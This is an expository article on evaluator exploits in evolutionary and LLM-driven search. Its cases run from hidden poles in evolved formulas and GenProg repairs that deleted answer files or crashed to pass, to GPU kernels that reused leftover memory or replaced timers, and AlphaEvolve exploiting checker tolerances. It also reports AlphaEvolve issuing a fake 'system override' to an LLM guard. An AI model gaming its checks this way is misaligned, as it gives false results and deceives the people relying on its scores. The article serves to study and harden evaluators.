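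The check can also reject a nearly perfect answer. Several of Dick's runs without intervals found exp(*y* × log *x*), which equals *x* to the power *y* everywhere except at *x* = 0, where the logarithm is undefined. The interval method would always reject that formula, because the permitted range of *x* included zero.

Rejecting invalid formulas also slows the search. Their share of Dick's populations hardly fell over 250 generations, because mutation and crossover kept producing new ones. Dick therefore changed how the program makes offspring. After each alteration, the program recalculates the range at the operation just above the new branch. If the result is undefined, it tries other operations until one works, then moves up the tree. This sped up the search on most of the problems.

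### A division that cannot blow up

Another remedy is to replace division with a similar operation that has no pole. Ni, Drieberg and Rockett (2013), in *The use of an analytic quotient operator in genetic programming*, proposed

aq(*x*, *y*) = *x*/√(1 + *y*²)

The square root is never less than 1, so the result is never larger in size than *x*. When *y* is large, the analytic quotient is close to ordinary division, except that it loses the sign of *y*. For example, aq(1, 10) is 0.0995 instead of 0.1. When *y* is close to zero, the two differ greatly, and aq(1, 0.0001) is almost exactly 1 instead of 10,000. In the earlier example, the extra term would never exceed 0.001.

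Ni and colleagues found that the analytic quotient gave lower mean squared errors than division, protected or not, across a range of regression tasks. They attribute this mainly to the removal of jumps and poles. The optimisation package HeuristicLab includes the analytic quotient as an alternative to protected division.

In *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman-α Forest Emulator*, Behmer, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for simple formulas for how 11 physical parameters affect the light that hydrogen gas absorbs from distant quasars. They used PySR, a symbolic regression package that lets users choose the operations. Their early runs included ordinary division, but they later replaced it with the analytic quotient because a denominator close to zero can create a pole.

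One of their published formulas contains the denominator (exp(*k*²) − 1.822)² + 1, where *k* is a measure of scale that runs from 0 to 1. The part in brackets is zero when *k* is about 0.77. Without the replacement for ordinary division, the "+ 1" would be missing and the same tree would have a pole there, well inside the range of the data.

Behmer and colleagues found that a formula without poles could still have the wrong slope, even if it matched the values to within 1 per cent. They needed correct slopes to forecast how precisely future observations could determine each parameter, so they added a penalty for wrong slopes to the fitness function. With this penalty, the formulas for nine of the 11 parameters passed their test.

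Some physical laws have poles, which is also a reason to keep ordinary division. For example, a simple model of a vibrating structure without friction predicts an infinite response at its resonant frequency. In *Complex Equation Learner*, Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026) object that restricting denominators narrows the set of laws a program can discover. Their program adjusts the constants in a network of operations step by step instead of evolving trees. It allows the constants to be complex numbers during training, which lets it get around a pole. It recovered pole-like behaviour from experimental vibration data. An interval check would have rejected a formula with that behaviour, and the analytic quotient could only have approximated it.

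### Is this ordinary overfitting?

A model overfits when it fits accidental details of its training data and so does worse on new data. Pennachin and colleagues fairly describe hidden poles as "a particularly damaging kind of overfitting". In the example, the pole survived selection because it helped the formula fit two measurement errors. The scoring code has no bug, since it calculates the error correctly at every data point. Whether the formula counts as an exploit depends on whether using too few data points is a fault in the evaluator.

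The usual remedies for overfitting may not work here. More data makes a pole narrower without limiting its height. If the measurements were 0.01 apart instead of 0.1, a pole midway between two of them could add the same 0.02 at each neighbour with a numerator of 0.0001. The strip where the error exceeds 1 would be a tenth as wide, and random test points would be even less likely to land in it.

The runs on 6 sin(*x*) cos(*y*) help distinguish poles from milder overfitting. Interval arithmetic and scaling together eliminated the destructive errors, which had affected 71 per cent of runs, but a third of the runs still did worse than the average answer. Most of these failures are probably ordinary overfitting, since 20 points are few for a function of two variables. A pole just outside the range of the training points could explain some of them.

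The formulas with poles would have been much harder to notice than the brake controllers. Feldt became suspicious because the controllers' scores were nearly perfect almost at once, whereas in the example above the pole only reduces a small error to a smaller one. The experimenters also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, and the anecdotes include no such count. They knew the true formulas, so they could measure how often a good score went with a useless result.

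## Programs that got top marks when their checker failed

Unlike an evolved formula, which can only return a number, an evolved program can also delete files, crash or run forever. Because it runs on the same computer as the code that checks it, it can break the checker. This happened in many ways in work on GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution.

### How GenProg scores a repair

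*A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair* (Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) describes GenProg, which starts with the source code of a faulty program, at least one test that the program fails because of the bug, and several tests that it passes. GenProg makes 40 copies of the program and mutates them without writing new code, by deleting a statement, swapping two statements or inserting a copy of one from elsewhere in the program.

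The fitness function compiles each variant, runs it on the tests and adds up the weights of the tests it passes. A variant scores zero if it does not compile or exceeds the time limit (usually five seconds). GenProg deletes the 20 lowest-scoring variants, refills the population from the other 20 and stops as soon as one variant passes every test.

The method can fix real bugs. On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's Zune music players froze because a loop that worked out the year never ended on the last day of a leap year. GenProg repaired that loop by moving one subtraction a few lines down. But the search also ends if a variant passes every test because of a fault in the checker, and GenProg then returns that variant as the repair.

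### The empty list, the deleted file and the sleeping program

Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, described several such variants in the slides for a 2013 keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. Three of the cases later appeared in the collection by Lehman, Weimer and colleagues.

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg's repair always returned an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order. A sound test would also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

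In another experiment, the test compared a candidate's output file with a file of correct output. Weimer's slide gives the repair as "delete trusted-output.txt, output nothing". Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files of correct output, and the test then gave it and all its peers perfect scores.

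The two versions suggest slightly different faults. If the test treated a missing file as an empty one, only programs that printed nothing would match it. If it counted differences, as in the earlier example of a missing file, every program would pass, whatever it printed. The second fault fits the account of the peers better. With that fault, the program that deleted the files would have gained no advantage over those tested after it, because they would all have had perfect scores.

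Lehman and colleagues cite Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, for this case. That paper does not mention the case but describes conditions in which it could have happened. Schulte and colleagues mutated low-level machine instructions without any safety checks, and some variants ignored the usual signals to stop. They left out two programs because the test setup did not isolate badly behaved variants well enough. They ran the tests in a virtual machine, which protects the host computer but not a file of correct answers stored inside the virtual machine.

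In the third case, the experimenters limited each candidate's processor time to stop infinite loops, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses almost no processor time, so it never reaches the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped both the loops and the sleepers. Neither account explains how sleeping could earn a high score, since a program that never finishes may produce no output to compare. Weimer lists the sleepers under "sandboxing", next to programs that used so much memory that Linux sometimes killed GenProg itself. The sleepers may therefore have stalled the evaluation without scoring well. They would have scored well only if some test passed every program that stayed within its processor limit.

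### A crash that counted as a pass

Another of Weimer's cases is closer to the fail-open evaluators described earlier. While GenProg was repairing the PHP programming language, PHP's own test software and the GenProg code that called it interpreted a status number differently. GenProg's repair made the program crash every time, which the tests recorded as a pass.

Weimer attributes the error to "mis-communicated bit shifting" without giving the numbers, but the usual Unix layout shows how it could happen. When a program ends, the system puts its exit code, which is zero for success, in the upper eight bits of a 16-bit status. If the program crashed, the lower bits identify the kind of crash. An ordinary failure with exit code 1 gives a status of 256, and an illegal memory access gives 11. Software can recover the exit code by shifting the status eight places to the right, which is the same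 as dividing by 256 and dropping the remainder. This turns 256 into 1, but it turns 11 into 0, the code for success.

Other repairs passed because the tests had gaps. On what Weimer calls "Day 1", GenProg worked on a web server with a security hole in the function that receives data from users. With five tests, GenProg removed the whole function. With a sixth, it produced a good repair.

Such shortcuts may have turned up partly because they were only a few mutations away. Deleting a single print statement can make a program output nothing. A later lecture, *Automated Program Repair*, adds that about 99 per cent of GenProg's candidates had identical test results. Selection therefore rarely had grounds to favour one candidate over another, and little guided the search towards a repair that needed many steps.

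Weimer did not count these cases, but other evidence shows that GenProg's successful repairs were not generally tricks. In *Fixing software bugs in 10 minutes or less using evolutionary computation*, Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues describe sending 100,000 randomly generated requests to repaired web servers. The requests revealed no new errors, and the repairs also blocked variants of the original attacks. Random requests might not reveal a missing function, but the repaired servers also handled a sample of normal traffic correctly.

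### A score with no upper limit

GenProg's score has a maximum, so an exploit can at best tie with a genuine repair. Recent searches for faster GPU programs use a score that has none. A GPU is a chip that carries out many calculations at once, and most large AI models run on GPUs. The small programs that do the calculations are called kernels. KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 tasks, supplies calculations written with the machine-learning library PyTorch and asks for a faster kernel for each. The score is

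speed-up = PyTorch's running time ÷ the new kernel's running time

If PyTorch takes 10 milliseconds, a kernel that takes 5 milliseconds scores 2 and one that takes 0.01 milliseconds scores 1,000. The score grows without limit as the measured time approaches zero. A legitimate kernel's score is limited because the GPU needs some time to read the data, calculate and write the result, but a kernel that skips the work or hides it from the timer can score much higher.

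One false score can dominate an average. Suppose 99 kernels each have a speed-up of 1.2 and one has a false speed-up of 1,000. The ordinary average is 11.2. The geometric mean, which is the hundredth root of the product of the 100 scores, is 1.28, and the median is still 1.2.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that evolved kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe four stages:

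1. A language model rewrites the PyTorch code so that all its inputs are explicit.
2. A language model translates this into a CUDA kernel. If the kernel fails to compile or gives the wrong result, the model sees a summary of the error and tries again.
3. An evolutionary search makes the working kernel faster. In each round, language models see up to five earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and write four new ones. Some prompts ask for a combination of several parents.
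4. The system stores successful kernels in an archive and uses them as examples for related tasks.

In the third stage, only kernels that passed the correctness check were given to the models as examples, and they were listed in order of speed-up. A kernel that passed the check without doing the calculation would probably appear last, as the best example. If a language model copied its approach, the exploit would spread, much as it would through inheritance in ordinary evolution.

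Sakana's announcement claimed that the system could make PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster, but the median speed-up in the report was 1.34 times over all 250 tasks. On the 186 tasks where the best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch, the median was 1.52 times.

Sakana also released the kernels, which let outsiders test them. A Twitter user called main_horse helped identify a fault, and the report now says the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The report says this happened in "a small percentage of cases", while Sakana's public statement, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), said "a number of cases". Neither gives a count. A small percentage would barely change the median speed-up, but it could account for many of the largest ones.

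The news site Hackster reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) that outside testers could not confirm the speed-ups. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated". Ha expected the corrected gains to be closer to 10 to 100 per cent, or speed-ups of 1.1 to 2 times, according to Techmeme's summary, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

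Sakana did not describe the memory exploit in detail, but *KernelBench v0.1*, Stanford Scaling Intelligence's update to its own benchmark, lists one that fits Sakana's account. The evaluator first runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. If the evaluator then releases that memory, the new kernel may receive the same block for its own output. If the kernel does nothing, the old answer stays there, and the evaluator marks it correct and records a very short running time.

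At least one of the report's most impressive results has a different problem. The system's kernels ran 85 to 112 times as fast as PyTorch on a task that normalises data so that each group of numbers averages zero, and then takes the average of everything. The answer is therefore always zero, and *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later removed this task and two others for that reason.

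A kernel that skips the calculation and returns zero is correct on this task for every input, and a human programmer who noticed the pattern would do the same. But the speed-up doesn't measure how well the system writes kernels for calculations that someone needs. Lange and colleagues had checked their top kernels on a range of inputs, but this could not reveal the problem because zero is the right answer for all of them.

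### The revised numbers

Sakana's researchers returned to the problem in September 2025 with *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025). Their updated system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, well ahead of a rival system. When they excluded every task with a known loophole, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels on the excluded tasks had false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

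If 3.13 is an ordinary average over 200 tasks, three or four such kernels with false scores of 100 would be enough to raise it from 1.49. The lower figure is not an exact correction, because it covers fewer tasks and some of the excluded ones may have had genuine speed-ups.

The team also built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several inputs and starting values and measures running time in more than one way. On its tasks, the evolved kernels reached speed-ups of up to 2.5 times for ordinary calculations and less for those used in training. Some gains still depended on the shape of the input. Kernels for two simple operations became slower relative to PyTorch when the shape changed, while kernels for part of an image-recognition network kept their advantage.

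The new system also used language models to screen kernels before running them. Three models looked for compilation errors, memory errors and wrong results, with accuracies of 82, 80 and 73 per cent. In each round, the system tested the four most promising of eight kernels on a GPU. The screening raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70 per cent to 80–85 per cent on ordinary calculations. It could save GPU time, but its error rates were too high for it to replace the test.

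### Counting invalid speed-ups

Several projects in 2026 looked systematically for invalid kernels, and two give percentages, which the older anecdotes lack. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5 per cent of the total. It detected them with runtime checks and language models that read the code.

| What the kernel did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
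|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced the functions that measured its running time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moved work to a part of the GPU's schedule that the timer did not cover | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored correct results during the check and returned them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other faults | 29 | 0.7% |

The most common fault was calculating with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. A kernel that does this still does the work, but faster and less accurately. Its speed might double, which would not surprise anyone. The next three faults can produce almost any speed-up, because the measured time no longer reflects the work done. A collection of anecdotes would probably have included those and missed many of the 259.

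*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs in which AI agents reported speed-ups above 1,000×. After the first run, their kernels could return stored results and still pass the correctness check.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven language models on KernelBench in May 2026. Each model wrote five kernels per task, and the fastest correct one counted. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a geometric mean speed-up over PyTorch of 1.43 under the usual rules. Under stricter rules it was 0.88, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

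One of GPT-5.5's kernels had a reported speed-up of 374x. Its task was to replace every negative number in the input with zero and leave the rest unchanged. KernelBench's test inputs are drawn between 0 and 1, so they contained no negative numbers. The kernel checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged.

To catch such shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues added three sets of inputs by multiplying the original values by 3, 0.01 and −1. They first ran the PyTorch version on every set and dropped two of 1,000 that caused errors or produced infinity or NaN. The new tests affected 11.6 per cent of the problems. The 14.5 per cent in *SOL-ExecBench* is a share of submissions, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A kernel might also fail the new tests because of an ordinary bug.

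Most of the fall from 1.43 to 0.88 came from correcting the baseline. KernelBench had timed PyTorch with a faster mode for multiplying matrices switched off, so a kernel could appear faster just by using that mode. On tasks that chain several operations together, a fair baseline cut GPT-5.5's speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs then cut it only to 0.85. On single operations the new inputs mattered more, lowering the speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17 before any change to the baseline. The slow baseline moderately inflated many scores, while the shortcuts affected only a few but inflated them enormously.

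None of these models evolved its kernels over many generations, although choosing the best of five is a weak form of selection. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found that exploits can appear even without pressure to optimise. Two of its kernels returned only zeros and passed. Like checkers of mathematical objects, KernelBench has to allow for differences in rounding, so it accepts results that are slightly off. For 32-bit numbers, the allowed difference is 0.0001 plus 0.0001 times the candidate's own output. If the candidate outputs zero, the allowed difference is 0.0001, so zero passes whenever the correct value is within 0.0001 of zero. In some tasks, every correct value is that small.

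Multiplying the inputs by 3 might not expose these kernels. A correct value of 0.00005 might become 0.00015, but Zhang and colleagues allow differences of up to 0.001. A better test would measure the error relative to the size of the correct result.

### Comparing the repairs

The faults in this section call for different repairs, and each repair leaves gaps that another has to cover.

| Repair | What it would catch | What could still pass |
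|---|---|---|
| Treat a crash, missing file or missing output as a failure | The deleted answer file, the crash that counted as a pass, and the empty list | Kernels that return stored or leftover results |
| Keep the answers and scoring code out of the candidate's reach | The deleted answer file, leftover results in memory, and replaced timing functions | The empty list and the kernel that returned its input |
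| Use fresh inputs with different signs and sizes | The kernel that returned its input, and stored results | The empty list, leftover results and timing faults |
| Measure elapsed time independently | Sleeping programs, replaced timing functions and hidden work | The kernel that returned its input, and calculations with too little precision |

Treating missing output as a failure is the easiest of these, but it can reject correct programs. An empty list is the right answer when the input is empty, so the sorting test should compare the output with the input instead of rejecting every empty list. If the file of correct answers is missing, the evaluator itself has broken, and the experimenter should stop the run and restore the file because every later score is worthless.

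Isolating a candidate program works only if it blocks access to whatever the program could exploit. For a GPU kernel, the evaluator can run the candidate before the PyTorch version, so that no correct answer is in memory yet, or fill the memory with meaningless values first. It can also keep the timer in a separate process that the candidate cannot alter.

Fresh inputs help only if they differ in a way that exposes the fault. New random numbers between 0 and 1 would defeat a kernel that returns stored results, if the evaluator changes them between timed runs, but they would not expose one that ignores negative numbers. A kernel that returns an answer left in memory could still pass if the evaluator runs PyTorch on each new input just before the kernel, because the leftover answer will be new too.

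Weimer suggests checking, before a search begins, whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. An empty program would have exposed the fault in the sorting test, and a program that always crashes would have exposed the misread PHP status. A kernel that does nothing could expose the reused memory. These trials would not have revealed the deleted file or the altered timers, because those faults appear only when a program interferes with its evaluation.

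Language models, unlike random mutation, can be told not to exploit the benchmark. After the false speed-ups above 1,000, *Agentic Kernel Optimization* put rules against doing so into every agent's first prompt. Such rules can make exploits rarer, but they do not change how programs are scored, so selection still favours any exploit that appears.

*Kernel Foundry* (2026), an evolutionary kernel optimiser, combines rules in its prompts with a language model that compares each kernel with the original calculation and discards suspicious ones. It applies this filter from the first kernels onwards, so the exploits it catches never become parents. If it checked only the final winner, an exploit's descendants could already have filled the population.

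Automated inspection can also miss simple cases. The two kernels that returned only zeros passed a scan for forbidden calls to existing software libraries, because they skipped the calculation and so made no such calls.

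## Mathematical constructions that exploited rounding and tolerances

Like KernelBench, many checkers of mathematical constructions accept small numerical errors, but in mathematics a tiny error can make the result false. For example, a record circle packing is invalid if two circles overlap by even a billionth. The best documented cases come from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary system.

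### How AlphaEvolve works

The user gives AlphaEvolve a starting program and a scoring function. In each round, AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from a database and shows them, with their scores, to a language model, which proposes changes to one of them. AlphaEvolve then runs the new program, scores the result and stores the program with its score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, used a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.

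Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried the system on 67 problems. For most of them, the evolved program was a search routine. It had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and it was scored on the best object it reached. One call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of objects. This also gave a faulty checker more chances to fail, because a routine that keeps whatever scores best can hit a loophole that its code was not written to exploit.

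### Three exploits and their repairs

The first problem the team tried involved multiplying a function by a copy of itself shifted sideways by a distance between 0 and 1, then integrating the product. The function's score is the smallest value of this integral over all such shifts, divided by the square of the area under the function. Earlier work had proved that no function can score above 0.411.

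AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always settled on a highly irregular one that got "impossibly high scores". Georgiev and colleagues do not list the scores, but they trace them to the numerical integration. A numerical integration routine samples a function at a limited number of points and assumes it is smooth between them. If the routine uses different points for the two integrals in the ratio, a spiky function can be tall at one set and almost zero at the other, so the ratio can take nearly any value. Evolved formulas with poles between their data points exploit the same kind of gap between samples.

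The team did not rerun this problem, but they say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. The integral of a step function is a finite sum, so computing it doesn't miss anything between sample points. The sliding integral changes linearly between multiples of the step width, so its smallest value has to occur at one of those multiples.

The second exploit involved the problem of finding the fewest triangles a network can contain when it has a given share of all possible links. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each plotted as a point on a graph of triangles against links. The checker joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area was better.

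The true boundary is a chain of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between the ends of an arc passes below it, through combinations of links and triangles that no network can have. One arc runs from half of all possible links and no triangles to two thirds of possible links and two ninths of possible triangles. At 60 per cent of links, the straight line gives 13.3 per cent of triangles, but the true minimum is 14.2 per cent. The straight line understates the area under this arc by 4.8 per cent.

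AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much as possible, and got an area smaller than the true minimum. The mathematicians could see the mistake because they already knew the exact answer, but on an open problem they might have taken the same score for a discovery.

To repair the checker, they used the facts that the boundary never falls as links are added and never rises with a slope of more than 3. The new checker draws two lines from each point, one level to the left and one rising to the right at a slope of 3, then measures the area under all of them. That area is never smaller than the true one, so any error counts against the candidate. With this checker, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

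The third exploit concerned a question from Paul Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve searched for a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it. Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians, explains in the blog post *math discovery at scale* that the first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve responded by putting many of the corners in almost the same place. Two tight clusters of four corners would be enough, since each corner would be at practically the same distance from all four corners in the other cluster.

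The repaired checker kept the polygon's overall size constant and divided the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If two corners are 10⁻⁸ apart and their distances from a third differ by 10⁻⁸, dividing gives an error of 10⁸. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.

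### Designing a checker that is hard to exploit

Tao writes that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits and that designing a checker without them took considerable human effort. He recommends exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, which Keijzer used to reject formulas with hidden poles. When a measurement is uncertain, the checker should assume the worst case for the candidate.

The team followed this advice in the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve proposed the path as a list of positions. If the checker had tested only those positions, a sofa could have passed through a wall while moving from one to the next, much as Cheney's soft robots sank into the floor between time steps. The checker therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. For a three-dimensional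 version, this strict rule gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, which was below the team's best estimate of 1.84 but above the volume of about 1.77 for the better of the two earlier designs.

In another problem, the goal was to find cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. Two nearly parallel cylinders may touch only very far away, and the usual formula for the gap between them divides by a number close to zero. The team accepted contacts only inside a cube 100 units wide. AlphaEvolve reduced the total error to about 10⁻²³ for seven cylinders, an arrangement mathematicians had already shown to be possible, but could not get below 0.003 for eight.

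Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. Less familiar problems may take longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that led the system to valid solutions.

### What a tolerance of one millionth is worth

A checker's tolerance can raise the score in circle packing. The task is to place 26 circles of any sizes in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve are open systems modelled on AlphaEvolve. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), OpenEvolve's checker has a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and ShinkaEvolve's has 10⁻⁷, while AlphaEvolve's allows no overlap.

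Suppose a checker lets two circles overlap by a millionth and lets a circle stick out of the square by a millionth. Take any packing that it accepts and shrink every radius by half a millionth. The circles no longer overlap, and they stick out by at most half a millionth on each side, so they fit properly into a square whose side is 1.000001. The best total for that square is 1.000001 times the best total for the original one. Adding back the half-millionth for each circle gives the most that the tolerance can be worth:

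2.636 × 0.000001 + 26 × 0.0000005 = 0.0000156

The table compares this gain with the margins between published results.

| Source of the packing | Total radius | Margin over the row above | Margin as a multiple of 0.0000156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best known before AlphaEvolve | 2.634 | | |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586276 | 0.00186 | 119 |
| A user of OpenEvolve | 2.635977 | 0.000114 | 7 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.635983283 | 0.0000063 | 0.4 |
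| Exact packing (2026) | 2.635983085 | −0.0000002 | Below zero |

AlphaEvolve's improvement is far too large to be explained by such a tolerance. The step from 2.635977 to ShinkaEvolve's figure is less than half of what a tolerance of one millionth could add. Under that rule, a program that rediscovered a valid packing of 2.635977 could have raised its score to 2.635993 and reported a new record.

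The last row comes from *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (2026), which gives an exact packing that agrees with the current entry in Packomania, an online table of packing records. ShinkaEvolve's figure is 0.0000002 higher, but its tolerance could inflate it by as much as 0.0000016. The published ShinkaEvolve results openly include one total with the tolerance and one without, so 2.635983283 is probably the one with it. A reader who compares only the headline numbers would rank ShinkaEvolve's packing above one that is probably at least as good.

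Packomania lists 78 contacts in the best packing, where circles touch each other or the walls. A good search presses the circles as tightly as the checker allows at every contact, so it uses almost all of the overlap that the tolerance permits.

The amount a tolerance can add to the score also grows with the number of circles. With 110 circles, a tolerance of one millionth would add about 0.00006. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a small open system that set ten new Packomania records for between 101 and 114 circles, at a cost of $28. Outside verification was especially useful with that many circles, and the records passed it.

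One simple fix is to require a gap of one billionth between circles, and between circles and walls, instead of tolerating small overlaps. This would reduce the total radius by at most 0.000000016. The gap is millions of times larger than the rounding errors of 64-bit arithmetic, so a packing that passes is almost certainly valid.

### Checking with whole numbers

A checker can't require a gap between objects that have to touch. Six equal coins can all touch a seventh only if each also touches its neighbours, so requiring a gap would reject the correct answer. The same problem in higher dimensions is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

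In 11 dimensions, the record for the number of equal, non-overlapping spheres touching a central one was 592 until Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593. During the search, the checker added up the overlaps between spheres, which total zero in a valid arrangement. But 64-bit arithmetic rounds away an overlap much smaller than 10⁻¹⁶, so a computed total of zero would not have proved the arrangement valid. Georgiev and colleagues aimed for a total below about 10⁻²⁰, then used a short mathematical argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

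The exact version describes each sphere's direction by a point with 11 whole-number coordinates. The arrangement is valid if no two points are closer together than the farthest point is from the centre. In a triangle formed by the centre and any two of the points, the side opposite the centre is then at least as long as the other two sides. The angle at the centre is therefore at least as large as the other two angles, so it must be at least 60 degrees. Spheres that touch a central sphere of the same size do not overlap if their directions are at least 60 degrees apart.

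The squared distance between two points with whole-number coordinates is a whole number. A program can therefore check all 175,528 pairs without square roots, rounding or a tolerance, as long as it uses integers that cannot wrap around.

In April 2026, AI agents on EinsteinArena, a public platform for open problems, raised the record to 604. Together AI reports that the agents first cut the overlap from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁵⁰ and then rounded the coordinates to whole numbers, for example from 1.9999… to 2. Because even an overlap of 10⁻⁵⁰ is not allowed, the arrangement became valid only after the rounding.

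The 26-circle packing also has an exact check. Its file gives each position and radius to 50 decimal places, and the program reads them as exact fractions. It then tests 104 conditions for the walls and 325 for the pairs of circles, comparing squared distances to avoid taking square roots.

Exact checks are slower, which is a problem for a search that scores millions of objects. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues wrote both a fast floating-point checker, which they call "leaky", and a slower one that uses exact fractions. A fast checker can guide the search if an exact one tests the winners, although the search may then spend time on candidates that fail the final test.

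Other problems don't have this issue because their objects are discrete. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has since improved lower bounds on Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network can grow before certain patterns become unavoidable. A specific network without those patterns proves such a bound, and a program can check the network by counting.

### Did better models find more faults?

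Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap language model with one that cost about 15 times as much for input and 30 times as much for output. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach good scores. They did not count exploits, so the comparison does not show which model found more of them.

A better model may recognise the real solution early, leaving the search less time to find a loophole. On several classical inequalities, AlphaEvolve proposed the function known to be best within one or two rounds, even though its checkers used approximations. But a language model can also read a scoring function and plan around it, which random mutation cannot do. In a block-stacking problem, AlphaEvolve wrote the checker's tolerance into its own formula by name. The formula did not exploit the tolerance, since it kept the stack two tolerances inside the limit, but the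 same knowledge would help a program exploit a more forgiving rule.

AlphaEvolve planned an exploit in a logic puzzle where a program had to question three guards, some of whom might lie, to find a $110 prize. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should always have won, but it averaged only $83 because the guards misunderstood the convoluted questions. After some honest rewording, AlphaEvolve proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". In its final question, it announced a false system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth, which earned the full $110.

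In this case the weak model was part of the evaluator, and a better one might have understood the legitimate question. A fair test of the models that write the programs would run a weak one and a strong one against the same exploitable checker, score the same number of programs from each, and count the exploits.

### Missing by a hair

Exploiting the tolerance in the circle problem can gain only a tiny amount, because the gain is proportional to the tolerance. In a yes-or-no problem, an equally small tolerance can produce a false answer, as it did with the clustered polygon.

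Real records often beat earlier ones by very little, so an equally small gain that comes from a lenient checker can also pass as a record if nobody catches it. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution to 23 of the 67 problems "in a small way" and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It set a new record on one problem from Erdős by lowering the best bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924, and on another problem with an improvement in the eighth decimal place.

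An absurd score is easy to spot. If the radii of 26 circles added up to more than 2.877, the circles would have a larger total area than the unit square. A total of 2.63599 is below that limit, and an overlap of a millionth would be too small to see in a drawing of the packing.

Comparisons between systems have the same weakness. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open system, reports that the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems. It ran OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve under matched conditions but took AlphaEvolve's results from the published figures. When two results differ only in the last few digits, the comparison is fair only if their checkers were equally strict.

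Some of AlphaEvolve's records still depend on a tolerance. Georgiev and colleagues used it to look for small sets of points on a sphere such that every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. They accepted a set if its error was below 10⁻⁸, and several improved on published results. They call these sets high-precision candidates and leave to future work the proof that an exact solution lies close to each one.

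## What the cases share, and whether stronger search widens the gap

In every case so far, a formula or program met a situation its designers had not planned for, and the search kept the candidates that benefited. The cases differ in how the false success appeared in the results, which affects how easily an experimenter can notice the fault and whether a longer search makes the damage worse.

### Three kinds of false success

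Some evaluators have no highest score, so a fault can produce a number far beyond any legitimate result. Others have a highest score, such as a win or a penalty of zero, and the extreme value appears outside the score, for example in the coordinates of a move. Some candidates are never scored because the evaluator fails before it can penalize them.

| Kind | Cases | What the experimenter sees |
|---|---|---|
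| Scores with no limit | Stacked carbon atoms, twitching swimmers, the cartwheeling cheetah, kernels that skip the work or hide it from the timer | A number far beyond any honest result |
| Ordinary top scores reached through extreme values | The brake controllers, the five-in-a-row player, the polygon with clustered corners, formulas with hidden poles | A perfect score, a win or a slightly better fit |
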